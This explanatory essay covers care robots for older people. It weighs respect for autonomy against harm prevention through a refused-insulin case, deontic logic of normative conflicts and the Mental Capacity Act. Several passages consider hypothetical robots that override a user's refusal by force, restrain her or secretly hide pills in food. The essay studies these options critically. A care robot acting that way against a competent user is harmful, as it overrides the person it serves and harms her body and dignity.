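# Respect for autonomy and harm prevention in care robots

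## Care robots and the two principles

A care robot is a machine that helps a person with daily living or health, at home or in a care institution. The person in its care is the user, who may not be the owner, since a city government, a nursing home or the user's daughter may have paid for it. Most users are old and many live alone. Nearly everyone accepts the principles of respect for autonomy and harm prevention. Respect for autonomy is the principle that others should follow a person's own decisions about that person's life and body. Harm prevention is the principle that an agent should stop harm from happening. These principles conflict when a user refuses a medicine that the robot is there to help with, or tells the robot to do something that will hurt them, as some user eventually will. If a user refuses a medicine, the robot should accept the refusal according to respect for autonomy,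 but not according to harm prevention.

### What care robots do in 2026

*Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen et al., 2025) divides care robots into two overlapping groups. Physically assistive robots fetch, carry and lift, while socially assistive robots talk, give reminders and keep people company. Most of the robots that have reached private homes in significant numbers are socially assistive.

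ElliQ, a lamp-shaped tabletop device with a touch screen from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, has been on sale since 2022. It speaks unprompted when its user walks into the room, suggests exercises, gives medication reminders and connects calls to relatives. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Forget Gen Z*, interviewed an 88-year-old user in New York State who likes the company but sometimes has to tell the device to leave him alone for a while, a mild form of refusal. South Korean local governments hand out talking dolls for similar purposes. The startup Hyodol says about 14,500 of its dolls are in use, according to Malay Mail's *South Korea turns to AI dolls to combat elderly loneliness* (2026). The city of Daejeon gave 1,000 older people living alone a different doll, Kumdori, to monitor their safety and health, and one of these drew attention for saving its user's life, according to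 The Korea Times' *Competition heats up to attract elderly users in AI robot market* (2025).

These products already differ in how they call for help. Hyodol alerts a control centre when it detects no movement for 24 hours, as Aju Daily reported in 2023, whereas ElliQ asks the user first. In AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, Dor Skuler of Intuition Robotics recalls a user who kept telling the robot that she felt unwell. The robot asked her permission to tell her contact person, and she ended up in an emergency room with a urinary infection that had become sepsis. Skuler adds that ElliQ does nothing without the user's permission, so it would have told no one if she had refused. Clinicians and families, as well as users, can now set goals for ElliQ, including medication adherence, according to AiNews' *ElliQ expands into proactive care with new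 AI health agent*, a newsletter item that relays the maker's account.

Nursing homes have a wider range of machines, most of which do only a few tasks. Chen's *Robôs cuidadores* describes a waist-high robot in Jiangsu, eastern China, that makes rounds, reminds staff to turn bedridden residents, announces medication times and notifies medical staff of unusual heart rate or breathing. The state-run Global Times reports in *How large is China's companion robot market* that a wheeled humanoid in a Shenzhen home delivers necessities and folds clothes. A Beijing eldercare centre that opened in March 2026 has deployed 43 robots, from a pancake machine to massage arms. Officials said in The Straits Times' *'You don't feel so alone'* that about ten had since been sent back for changes.

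Hands-on help is much further behind. In a demonstration described in The Star's *AI robots may hold key to nursing Japan's ageing population* (2025), AIREC, a 150-kilogram humanoid at Waseda University in Tokyo, rolled a man onto his side, a movement carers use to change diapers and prevent bedsores. AIREC can also help a person sit up or put on socks, but its lead researcher does not expect it to be ready for care facilities until around 2030, at a price of at least 10 million yen (about $67,000), as Tuoi Tre News (2025) reported. According to slides from JST, the Japanese science agency behind the programme, the current level is one robot doing one specific task, and the aims for 2030 are walking assistance and bed baths.

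NEO, a humanoid robot for private homes made by the company 1X, went on pre-order in October 2025 at $20,000. SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* reports that when the *Wall Street Journal* spent a day with NEO, a person in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything it did. In an early press test, NEO took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. The head of 1X has promised that NEO will do most tasks by itself later in 2026, though not very well at first.

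So reminding, monitoring, delivering and alerting are in service, help with dressing is still at the prototype stage, and a home robot that walks up to a person and gives her an injection is not a product at all. (Insulin pumps do deliver insulin automatically, but the patient wears the pump and can take it off.)

Even so, the ethics literature often describes more capable robots. Austria's Bioethics Commission explained in *Robots in the Care of Older People* (2018) that most studies used fictitious examples because care robots that learn and work largely without human control were still a project of the future. Ramanayake and Nallur (2022), in *A Small Set of Ethical Challenges For Elder-care Robots*, found no evidence of ethical reasoning in commercial products. The invented examples tend to involve medication or illness. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024),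 a simulated robot reminds a resident to take a dose, does not detect the resident taking it, and must then choose whether to report to an off-site care worker, let the matter rest or remind the resident again. In Robohub's *Survey evaluate ethics of health related privacy with care robots*, a woman called Annie refuses her medication at home. The robot in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) works with diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre, where it shows them their exercises, encourages them when they stop early and suspends the session if exercising causes physical problems. Some of these scenarios have been implemented in working software, but none provides evidence of what a robot has done to a real patient.

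### Refused insulin and a refused vitamin

In a hypothetical case, a woman with diabetes lives alone with a home robot. The robot keeps her insulin schedule, brings her the injection pen and checks whether she has used it. In a more demanding version, the robot is an invented one that can also give the injection. One morning she refuses the insulin, and on another she refuses a vitamin tablet.

Her words may be the same on both mornings, and so may the robot's instructions to offer the item and record whether she took it, but the potential harm differs. Insulin lets the body take sugar out of the blood. In type 1 diabetes the body makes little or no insulin, and going without it can lead within a day or so to ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that is fatal if untreated. In type 2 diabetes, which is much more common, one missed dose often causes little more than a high blood sugar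 reading. Missing one vitamin tablet will almost never make any difference. A robot whose only rule is based on whether she refused, or on whether she took the item, treats all these cases alike.

In the reverse case, the same user has taken a full dose of insulin and an hour later tells the robot to bring her the pen again. Here the robot does harm by obeying. Other writers have posed more brutal versions. Ramanayake and Nallur ask whether a patient-carrying robot should obey a bedridden user who orders it to drop him from the balcony, and Robohub's *Should a carebot bring an alcoholic a drink* reports a poll on the question in its title.

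Refusals and requests raise different problems, so separate terms for the robot's responses to them are useful. A robot overrides a user when it acts against her refusal, and declines her request when it does not carry it out. It can also escalate, which means passing the matter to a human carer, clinician or relative.

### Where the principles come from

Many clinicians now learn about respect for autonomy and harm prevention in the form that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress gave them. Their textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first published in 1979, sets out four principles: respect for autonomy, nonmaleficence (not inflicting harm), beneficence (preventing harm, removing it, and doing good) and justice (distributing benefits and burdens fairly). Beauchamp and Childress count harm prevention as part of beneficence rather than as a separate principle. They do not rank the four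 principles in advance. Each is a prima facie duty, which holds unless a stronger duty outweighs it in a particular case.

Respecting a person's autonomy means helping them make informed decisions as well as not interfering. For example, a clinician explains what insulin is for and what may happen without it. The principle applies fully only to people with decision-making capacity, the ability to understand and weigh the particular decision. Engineers use "autonomy" for something unrelated, a machine's ability to work without constant human control, so a highly autonomous robot does not necessarily respect its user's autonomy.

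Forty years after the textbook, the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence applied much of the scheme to machines. Its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) list respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means that people should be able to find out what a system does and why. The expert group conceded that these principles can conflict and that no fixed solution exists. Its example of a conflict between autonomy and prevention of harm was predictive policing rather than care, since surveillance may reduce crime but restrict liberty.

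Under the heading "prevention of harm", the experts mainly wrote in 2019 that AI systems should neither cause harm nor make it worse, which is closer to nonmaleficence than to prevention. A designer following the heading would build a robot that steps in when its user skips her insulin, but one following the text beneath it might build a robot that only avoids causing or worsening harm itself. Leineweber and colleagues avoid this ambiguity in their review by listing beneficence and nonmaleficence separately, alongside autonomy, justice and explicability.

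### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Hutler, Rieder and colleagues (2023), in *Designing robots that do no harm*, distinguish nonmaleficence from beneficence. Nonmaleficence forbids an agent to cause harm directly, but it can be consistent with allowing harm through inaction. Their example is a surgeon who might save a patient's limb with a risky operation. Beneficence favors operating, but nonmaleficence counts against it because the operation itself may injure the patient. They add that Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics blurs this distinction. Under this science-fiction rule, a robot may neither injure a human being nor, through inaction, allow one to come to harm.

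A home robot programmed with the First Law would have to prevent harm to people as well as avoid injuring them. Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* that a robot ordered to protect people might stop them from doing anything at all, because the less they do, the less likely they are to get hurt. Without a limit, harm prevention would completely override respect for autonomy. Nonmaleficence is less likely to do so, since a robot can usually avoid injuring anyone by standing still.

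When the user refuses her insulin and the robot puts the pen away, any harm that follows comes from her diabetes. On Hutler and colleagues' reading, putting the pen away may therefore conflict only with harm prevention, not with nonmaleficence. When she asks for a second dose, bringing it would conflict with both principles, because the robot would be supplying the means of an overdose. On this view, a robot has more reason to decline a harmful request than to override a harmful refusal, even if the user ends up equally ill.

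The distinction may matter less in a robot's case. A passer-by who fails to give a stranger insulin has done nothing wrong, but a nurse who silently skips a patient's dose has. If the family cancelled the nurse's morning visit because the robot was there, the robot's inaction looks more like the nurse's. Hutler and colleagues allow for this when they say designers must settle a robot's "sphere of responsibility" and specify which harms it has to prevent. But a nurse whose patient refuses insulin has not skipped the dose, and responsibility for offering the insulin, explaining it and noticing that it went untaken does not include permission to inject it.

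Who would be harmed also matters. The Bioethics Commission discusses examples from Sharkey and Sharkey, two writers on robot ethics, in which a robot might turn off a forgotten hot plate, keep a user from climbing a shaky chair, take away fattening food or prevent a third glass of wine. The commission thought the first two interventions might seem reasonable and found the last two more troubling. For the commission, the crucial question was whether the user had consented to the restriction and could change it. But a forgotten hot plate can also start a fire that kills neighbours, who have not consented to the risk. Respect for autonomy covers a person's decisions about her own life and body, so it does not entitle her to endanger others by leaving the stove on. Refusing insulin mostly endangers the woman who refuses it, and interfering for her own good is paternalism, which needs a justification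 that putting out a fire does not.

Overriding a refusal can also cause harm. If the robot could inject insulin, it would have to hold still a person who is pulling away from the needle, and an arm strong enough to roll a man onto his side is strong enough to bruise him. Even a painless injection could be dangerous. Insulin lowers blood sugar whether or not the user has eaten, so a dose without a meal, or on top of another dose, can cause hypoglycaemia, in which blood sugar falls so low that a person becomes confused, may lose consciousness and can die. A user who refuses may have skipped breakfast, feel shaky already, or have injected herself from another pen while the robot was charging. Her refusal would then be the best available evidence that the injection is unsafe. The simulated robot in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* starts from the fact that it has not detected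 the resident taking the medication, but the resident may have taken it undetected. That possibility hardly matters if the robot only gives a reminder, but it could make an injection fatal.

However, leaving users to do a task themselves can also be dangerous. Richmond, in *Safe and sound*, describes a case that involved no robot. A fiercely independent man in his eighties was on insulin and staying temporarily in a nursing home, where staff had seen him dial wrong doses on his insulin pen. They attributed this to failing eyesight.

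Forcing a patient to take the vitamin would prevent no harm that could justify the force, so an override is absurd. Forcing the insulin may prevent serious harm, but force itself harms the patient, so nonmaleficence and respect for autonomy both count against it and only harm prevention counts in its favor. Escalating to a care worker does less harm, but Ramanayake and Nallur note that an unnecessary alert can take the worker away from a patient who needs the help more.

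### Machine ethics

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines act in line with moral principles. Hutler and colleagues call their version "ethics for robots". They distinguish it from the ethics of how people should build and use robots, and say it is needed when no human is overseeing what the robot does. A carer who is present can hear the refusal, ask about breakfast and make the decision herself. If the robot is alone with the user, it may respond with another reminder, a phone call, a log entry or nothing. Somebody chose that response in advance, perhaps without noticing that it was a moral choice. NEO's remote operators would not necessarily be available to decide, since the owner has to schedule a session and let the operator in. ElliQ's request for permission and Hyodol's 24-hour alarm can be seen as small examples of machine ethics already on the market.

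The Bioethics Commission cites the argument that building moral judgment into machines is problematic unless they are moral agents, and that the rules would be enormously simplified in any case. Hutler and colleagues accept much of this. They do not claim that robots can match a clinician's judgment, and they would have trained people do any task too morally complex for a robot. They base their case for machine ethics on what they call the Partnership Principle: a person may not hand a task to an autonomous robot without good reason to believe that the robot will keep to the obligations that bind the person. For example, a nurse who may not force insulin on a patient may not send a robot to do it, or send one that ignores a missed dose she would have a duty to notice.

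## Why both duties cannot be met at once

A nurse who hands her morning visit to a robot also hands it two duties, to follow the patient's decisions and to keep the patient from harm. On most mornings, giving the injection meets both duties, but on the morning the patient refuses it, the robot can meet only one. Philosophers call this a normative conflict, in which an agent ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both. *Prima Facie Norms, Normative Conflicts, and Dilemmas*, Goble's survey of how logicians have handled such cases, starts with Ada, who has promised to take her son to the circus on the afternoon of a committee meeting. *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of conflict for a care robot that can obey its user only by leaving her without critical medication.

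Some normative conflicts are easy to resolve. If Ada's meeting is unimportant, she should go to the circus. Goble calls a conflict resolvable if one of the duties has priority over its rivals, and irresolvable if none does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* reserves the term "genuine moral dilemma" for conflicts in which neither requirement overrides the other. In Plato's example, a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who has since gone out of his mind and wants it back. Hardly anyone thinks the man should return it, so by that standard the case is a conflict but not a genuine dilemma. The refused vitamin is about as easy to resolve. The refused insulin may be harder, depending on the facts of the morning and on a short logical argument.

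### The derivation

In deontic logic, the logic of "ought", O(A) means that the agent ought to bring about A. Here the agent is the robot. Let A be "leave the refusal in force" and B be "see that she gets the dose". The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", → means "if … then", and ◇ means "it is possible that". The conflict then consists of three claims:

1. O(A): the robot ought to leave the refusal in force.
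2. O(B): the robot ought to see that she gets the dose.
3. ¬◇(A ∧ B): while she goes on refusing, the robot cannot do both.

Two general principles turn these claims into a contradiction. One is agglomeration, (O(A) ∧ O(B)) → O(A ∧ B), which combines two oughts into one. If the robot ought to bring the pen and ought to log the dose, then it ought to bring the pen and log the dose. The other is "ought implies can", O(A) → ◇A. Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so a tabletop device without arms has no duty to lift a woman who has fallen. Both principles hold for any action, including the combined action A ∧ B, which gives two more lines:

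4. O(A ∧ B), from 1 and 2 by agglomeration.
5. ◇(A ∧ B), from 4 by "ought implies can".

Line 5 contradicts line 3, so anyone who keeps both principles must reject one of the first three claims, which means denying that the robot was in a normative conflict.

Without the two principles, there is no contradiction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even a duty to do A, O(A), and a duty not to do A, O(¬A), would not contradict each other, because the contradictory of O(A) is ¬O(A), the absence of the duty. The clash also does not prove that the robot's rules are inconsistent. Ruth Marcus proposed in 1980 that a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can always obey all of them. "Follow her decisions" and "keep her from harm" pass this test because there could be a world in which she never refuses anything she needs, but this is little help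 to a designer whose user does refuse such things.

A second derivation does not need agglomeration. It uses the principle that a duty extends to whatever fulfilling it makes unavoidable (Goble calls this distribution or inheritance), and the principle that the same act cannot be both obligatory and forbidden, O(A) → ¬O(¬A). If she gets the dose while still refusing it, her refusal has not stayed in force. The duty to see that she gets the dose therefore includes a duty not to leave the refusal in force, O(¬A). But the duty to leave it in force, O(A), rules out O(¬A). Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, considers paradoxes that do not depend on agglomeration better founded than the familiar one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about this second derivation and describes it as odd that most of the debate has concerned the first.

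A person can work with a rule book that contains a contradiction, but a program that reasons in classical logic cannot, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose the program's rules include both P and not-P. Since P is true, "P or Q" is true for any Q. But P is also false, so Q must be true. If Q is "the robot ought to unlock the front door", the program can prove that the robot has this duty, and it can prove just as easily that the robot ought to keep the door locked.

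Much ordinary robot software instead runs through a list of if-then instructions and carries out the first that fits, without proving anything of this kind. Such a program will not break down on the morning of the refusal, but the order in which somebody typed the instructions will decide the moral question of whether to respect the refusal or prevent harm.

### Ways out of the contradiction

In 1962, E. J. Lemmon kept both duties in such conflicts and gave up "ought implies can". On his view, the robot ought to leave the refusal in force and ought to see that she gets the dose, and it will fail at one of them. This may well describe how a conscientious nurse feels, but it does not help the program, because agglomeration still produces a duty to do A and B together. Doing both is impossible, and in classical logic an impossibility entails everything, so by inheritance the robot ought to do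 everything. Goble calls this result deontic explosion and treats it as a reason to reject any logic of conflicts that allows it.

Bernard Williams in 1965 and Bas van Fraassen in 1973 gave up agglomeration instead. On their view, the robot ought to do A and ought to do B, but has no duty to do both together. This removes the first contradiction and the explosion. But the second derivation still holds, so they also need to reject inheritance or allow that an act can be both obligatory and forbidden. Lemmon himself remarked that a deontic logic that allows this contains only truisms and paradoxes.

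Giving up agglomeration also blocks useful inferences when no duties conflict. Goble takes an example from the philosopher John Horty. Smith ought to fight in the army or perform alternative national service, and he ought not to fight, so he ought to perform the service. A care robot will need the same kind of inference. If it ought to alert either the nurse or the daughter when the user misses a dose of insulin, and ought not to alert the daughter because the user has forbidden it, then it ought to alert the nurse. This conclusion follows only from the two duties combined, and a program without agglomeration cannot combine them.

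Combining duties only if the agent can carry out both is a repair that also fails as long as inheritance stays in place. By inheritance, if the robot ought to leave the refusal in force, it ought to leave the refusal in force or play the radio. The robot can satisfy this duty and the duty to see that she gets the dose by injecting her with the radio on, so the two combine. Once she has had the dose against her will, though, the refusal is no longer in force, and only playing the radio can satisfy the first duty. The robot therefore ought to play the radio, and the same argument applies to anything else that is possible during an injection. An earlier paper, *Normative conflicts and the logic of 'ought'* (2009), examines several logics designed to tolerate conflicts, finds them all unsatisfactory and offers a new one, so the difficulty is not limited to this repair.

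In 1930, W. D. Ross took a different approach, based on what he called prima facie duties, which Beauchamp and Childress later drew on. He listed seven, including keeping promises, making amends, doing good and not doing harm. In his best-known example, a person who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose comes upon the victims of an accident. The promise still counts, but the person's duty all things considered is to help. Ross admitted that the name "prima facie" is misleading, because it suggests that the weaker duty only seems to exist. On this view, the robot has a prima facie duty to respect her refusal and another to make sure she gets the dose. The principles in the derivation apply only to duties all things considered, and the robot has just one of those, so no contradiction arises.

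Ross's view immediately gives the right answer about the vitamin. It is also right that the stronger duty should prevail in the insulin case, but Ross offered no procedure for finding out which duty is stronger. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, object that his advice to rely on intuition lets people rationalise whatever they feel like doing. Instead, they had a program learn the priorities from ethicists' verdicts.

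A fixed ranking of the principles, though simpler, would give bad results in some cases. A robot that always put harm prevention first would force the vitamin on its user for a tiny benefit, and one that always put respect for autonomy first would bring her the second dose of insulin she asks for. A ranking also doesn't help when a principle conflicts with itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the novel *Sophie's Choice*, in which a concentration camp guard makes a mother choose which of her two children will live. A care robot would face the same kind of conflict if two nursing home residents fell at the same moment and no other robot was on duty. The refused insulin partly raises this problem too, since giving the injection and withholding it can both harm her.

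In a 2012 book, Horty proposes treating such duties as default reasons. Townsend and colleagues take their definition of normative conflict from the same book. A default reason supports a conclusion whenever its condition is met, unless a stronger reason that also applies supports the opposite. "She has refused" is a default reason for leaving the refusal in force (A), and "she will fall seriously ill without it" is a default reason for seeing that she gets the dose (B). If a designer gives the second reason priority, the program concludes only B. If neither has priority, there are two consistent sets of conclusions, one containing A and the other B. A bold program accepts whatever appears in at least one set, so it reports two conflicting duties but never a duty to do both. A cautious program accepts only what holds in every set, in this case "A or B". Both programs can still draw sensible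 conclusions despite the conflict, which is an advantage over classical logic, but the designer still needs a basis for giving either reason priority.

Other writers narrow the principles so that they no longer conflict. Alan Donagan held that moral rules are absolute but contain unstated conditions. "See that she gets the dose" could mean "see that she gets the dose if she consents", and then line 2 of the derivation is false whenever she refuses. But "leave her refusals in force" could equally mean "leave her refusals in force unless her life is at risk", and then line 1 is false. Both versions remove the contradiction, but they lead to opposite actions. Logic can show that some condition is necessary, but not which one. Engineers who write such conditions into a robot as "unless" clauses at least make the choice visible.

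The two oughts could also be of different kinds, perhaps a legal duty to respect the refusal and a medical duty to treat. Goble grants that this explains away some conflicts, but an agent still needs a common "ought" to act on. The robot can either inject her or not, whatever the sources of its duties. Assigning line 1 to the robot and line 2 to a nurse has a similar problem. Neither then has incompatible duties, but the nurse can do her duty only if the robot fails to do its own.

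Conflicts between rules need not be removed in advance. In *The Varieties of Permission*, Hansson contrasts rules with beliefs on this point. Someone who believes that La Paz is the capital of Bolivia and then hears that it is Sucre normally settles the matter straight away. A legal code, however, can let employers hire and fire as they please and also forbid discrimination, leaving the conflict to be decided case by case, sometimes with different results. A care robot should not keep recording both that a patient has taken her insulin and that she has not, but it can keep both the duty to respect her autonomy and the duty to prevent harm, provided it has some way of deciding between them when they conflict.

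### Telling a real conflict from an apparent one

The derivation also serves as a checklist, because a conflict is real only if all three premises are true. An agent may be unsure which duty prevails even though one of them does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this an epistemic conflict, and both sides in the debate over dilemmas agree that such conflicts exist. More information can resolve an epistemic conflict, but a genuine dilemma would remain even if the agent knew everything.

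Line 2 is the weak one in the vitamin case, because harm prevention applies only if there is harm to prevent, and here there is practically none. The robot might check that the tablet is an ordinary vitamin and that she has not mistaken it for something else. After that, there is nothing left to weigh against her refusal, and the robot should record it and leave her alone.

In the insulin case, the robot may lack information. It needs to know which type of diabetes she has, whether she has eaten, what her blood sugar is, and whether she has already injected herself. If this information shows that a dose would be unsafe, line 2 is false, and harm prevention and respect for autonomy both support putting the pen away.

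Respect for autonomy may not fully apply either. Anderson and colleagues count a patient's decision as fully autonomous only if she understands her situation and the likely consequences of going without treatment. She must also be sufficiently free of external constraints, such as pressure from others or lack of money, and of internal ones, such as pain, the effects of medication or irrational fear. A woman who refuses because she wrongly believes that she had her injection an hour ago does not understand her situation. One who is rationing insulin because she cannot afford more is under an external constraint. Neither failure entitles the robot to give the injection anyway. The women need correct information and money respectively, and might then accept it.

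"Ought implies can" provides another check on line 2. A device that can only talk has no duty to give her the dose by force, though it may have a weaker duty to remind her or to make sure that somebody knows. The full conflict arises only for a robot that can override her, so a maker that adds an injecting arm introduces a moral conflict that the earlier model did not have.

Line 3 may be false because there may be a third action that nobody has considered. For example, she may object to the robot rather than to the insulin, and accept the injection from a neighbour. Much of designing a care robot involves finding steps between obeying a refusal and overriding it. But a step resolves the conflict only if it satisfies both duties. Calling a nurse does not by itself satisfy the duty to see that she gets the dose, because she may refuse the nurse too.

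Line 3 also depends on time. Leaving the refusal in force at eight in the morning is incompatible with her getting the dose only if she has to have it then. If she can safely have it at ten, she may change her mind after breakfast and get the dose with her consent. Goble deliberately leaves time out and studies the conflict at a single moment, which is reasonable for a logician. But a designer has to put a time into line 3, and for insulin the deadline depends on the patient. Townsend and colleagues make the urgency of the medication one of the facts that determine what their robot does.

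The conflict remains after every check only if the patient has type 1 diabetes and high blood sugar, has had no insulin, understands what will happen, refuses for her own reasons, and has listened to everyone who might persuade her. Time must also be nearly up, and the robot must be able to inject. Few refusals will meet all these conditions, so a robot that treated every refusal as a dilemma would usually be wrong about the facts, but a designer cannot assume that no refusal will ever meet them.

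A maker can create a conflict if it promises the daughter that the robot will make sure her mother takes her insulin, and promises the mother that the robot will do nothing without her consent. Philosophers disagree about whether a conflict that arises from the agent's own wrongdoing is a genuine dilemma. Donagan thought it could be, and that this would not discredit moral theory. Thomas Hill held that morality must still guide the agent then, however the conflict arose. The maker could have avoided the conflict by making only one of the promises.

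### If the conflict is real

Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that a sound moral theory leaves no room for genuine dilemmas. Philosophers began to challenge this seriously only in the last sixty years or so. They usually argue from examples, such as Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn between joining the Free French forces and staying with a mother who had only him. Opponents reply that one duty may prevail even if we do not know which. According to *The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas*, Thomas Nagel gave a deeper reason to think dilemmas are genuine. He argued that values come from different sources that cannot always be compared, so there may be no fact about which is weightier. Respect for autonomy and harm prevention are plausible examples of such values, as no obvious unit measures both a stay in intensive care and the experience of a machine holding one's arm still. Lisa Tessman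 adds that some requirements are non-negotiable, meaning that no benefit can make up for violating them, so an agent will do wrong either way if two of them conflict.

Brink accepts that some conflicts are insoluble but denies that they are dilemmas. In his view, if neither prima facie duty outweighs the other, the agent's only duty all things considered is to satisfy one or the other, O(A ∨ B), where ∨ means "or". This works well for Marcus's example of twins in danger, where a rescuer can save either but not both. The rescuer does nothing wrong by saving just one, but, as Goble points out, going home to watch television would violate the duty to save one or the other.

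Brink's solution is less useful in the insulin case. If the robot does nothing, the refusal stays in force, which is A, so the robot has satisfied "A or B". It could hardly violate this duty except by struggling with her and spilling the dose. The disjunctive duty therefore permits the robot to do nothing here, although it rules out doing nothing in the twins' case.

The robot also cannot leave the matter undecided, because the patient goes without insulin while it computes, waits for a reply or repeats its reminder. A human carer who is still undecided is in the same position. Waiting is sensible as long as there is time and some prospect that the patient will change her mind. At the deadline, waiting any longer means letting the refusal stand.

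A rule such as "if duties conflict, take no action" still puts one duty ahead of the other. On the morning of the refusal, it gives respect for autonomy priority over harm prevention. When the user asks for a second dose of insulin, the robot leaves the pen in the drawer, and harm prevention takes priority. Perhaps both results are right, since overriding a refusal does a harm that declining a request does not. But the designer should choose them for that reason rather than assume that inaction is neutral. Townsend and colleagues state that in their approach, people make the moral choice beforehand and the robot only carries it out. If those people cannot agree, the software's default behavior becomes their choice.

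### What the robot still owes

The best-known remaining argument for moral dilemmas is based on guilt. Nair (2015) sets it out in *Moral dilemmas*: guilt is appropriate only if the agent ought to have acted differently, and in some hard cases guilt is appropriate whatever the agent did, so the agent must have done wrong either way. Opponents answer that the appropriate feeling may be regret, which does not imply wrongdoing. If a soldier will die unless an army medic amputates his leg with too little anaesthetic, the medic will intensely regret the pain but has no reason to feel guilty for operating. Calling the feeling guilt assumes that the agent did wrong, which is what the argument is supposed to prove. This objection seems right, so the argument from guilt does not settle whether genuine dilemmas exist.

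A designer does not need to settle whether moral dilemmas exist, because the two sides largely agree on the practical point that an overridden duty can still require something of the agent. Ross, who did not believe in dilemmas, thought that a person who breaks a trivial promise to a friend to help someone else should make it up to the friend. An apology or an explanation can therefore be due even if the agent chose correctly.

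The ways out of the contradiction differ in what they require afterwards. If the duty to see that she gets the dose contained the hidden condition "if she consents", then it never applied to the refusal, and a program written that way gives the robot no reason to return to the insulin before the next scheduled dose. If it was a prima facie duty that was outweighed, it still counts, so the robot should look in on her, offer the insulin again while it is still safe to take, and watch for signs of ketoacidosis. If harm prevention took priority and the robot injected her, she is owed an explanation of what it did and why, and an apology from the people who decided that it would. The refused vitamin leaves nothing to make up for, so the robot can offer her the next tablet tomorrow.

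## Who has the right to decide

A user's refusal gives a robot a reason to hold back only if she has the right to make the decision and is able to make it. Lawyers, clinicians and philosophers mostly agree that a competent adult decides what happens to her own body. They agree much less about people whose competence is in doubt, and many care robot users will be in that position at some point. Other people also have an interest in whether the user takes the insulin she refused. Her daughter may have bought the robot, a doctor prescribed the dose, and an engineer chose what the robot does when the user says no.

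### The test for capacity

The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, requires carers to assume that an adult has decision-making capacity until someone shows that she lacks it. They must try every practicable way of helping her to decide before concluding that she cannot, and an unwise decision alone does not prove incapacity.

She lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain makes her unable to make a particular decision at the time. To be able to make it, she must do four things:

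1. Understand the relevant information, including what is likely to happen if she says yes, says no or does not decide. Carers can explain it in simple words or pictures.
2. Retain the information long enough to decide. It does not matter if she has forgotten it by lunchtime.
3. Use or weigh the information in reaching her decision.
4. Communicate the decision by any means, such as speech, sign language or a blink.

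The ability to weigh information is the hardest of these abilities to judge from outside. A woman may describe the dangers of ketoacidosis correctly but be unable to weigh them because a delusion convinces her that her diabetes is a hoax. Another may know the dangers, care about them and still refuse insulin because she is tired of injections. Both can answer the same questions about insulin correctly, but only the second has capacity. Carers may not infer incapacity merely from a user's age, appearance or diagnosis.

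The test for capacity applies to one decision at one time. A decision about a vitamin requires very little understanding, so a user may be able to refuse one on a morning when she cannot decide about insulin. Temporary impairments count under the test, so she may also be unable to decide at eight o'clock but able to at ten. A maker therefore cannot rely on a permanent setting that records whether the user has capacity.

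According to *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental health charity Mind, friends and family can assess a person's capacity to make simple daily decisions, but a doctor or other health professional may have to assess it for decisions about medical treatment. A robot that decided that a patient lacked the capacity to refuse insulin would be taking over a clinician's task.

### Refusing treatment and treating without consent

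A competent adult may refuse treatment even if she will die without it. In *King's College Hospital v C* (2015), a woman who had damaged her kidneys in an overdose refused the dialysis that would probably have saved her. The Court of Protection, which hears cases under the Mental Capacity Act, found that she had capacity, so the hospital could not treat her against her will. *Advance Decisions*, a discussion paper by the barrister Ruck Keene (2026), cites the case to show that people may refuse treatment for reasons that have nothing to do with the treatment, or that doctors and social workers find deeply alien.

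Ruck Keene also warns against the "protection imperative", the judges' term for the pull professionals feel towards whichever outcome keeps a vulnerable person safe. It can lead them to set the threshold for capacity too high. An engineer who fears being responsible for a death will feel the same pull, and the engineer's threshold will apply to every user of that robot model.

The right to refuse treatment does not include a right to demand it. Ruck Keene notes that nobody can insist on a treatment that health professionals consider unnecessary or inappropriate. The user's request for a second dose of insulin therefore has much less legal force than her refusal of the first.

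If she does lack capacity, a carer may treat her without consent, provided the carer has taken reasonable steps to find out whether she lacks capacity and reasonably believes both that she does and that the treatment is in her best interests. To judge her best interests, the carer must consider her past and present wishes, her beliefs and values, and the views of people who care for her, where it is practicable to ask them. The carer must also consider whether and when she is likely to regain capacity, and look for a less restrictive way to achieve the same purpose.

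Stricter conditions apply to restraint, which includes using or threatening force against resistance and restricting a person's movement even if she does not resist. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) give the example of pulling someone away from a road. The carer must reasonably believe that restraint is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and the restraint must be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. Holding someone still for a vitamin would meet neither condition, but holding her still for insulin could meet both if she has type 1 diabetes, a dose is safe and nothing gentler has worked.

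These provisions protect "a person" who holds reasonable beliefs. A robot seems unlikely to qualify, so the protection would have to cover the daughter or care company that allowed it to inject. But neither was in the room, and a belief formed at installation, perhaps that the mother gets confused, is weak evidence of whether she could decide about insulin on this particular morning.

Consent matters for small acts of care as well. Lancaster (2023), in *Care robots in residential homes for elderly people*, argues that both robots and human nurses must obtain a patient's consent before giving care. Care without consent can reduce the patient's dignity, and Lancaster thinks many small reductions can add up to a devastating one. On this argument, a robot that hid an unwanted vitamin in a patient's porridge every morning would do real harm over time, although no single tablet would matter.

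### Supported decisions

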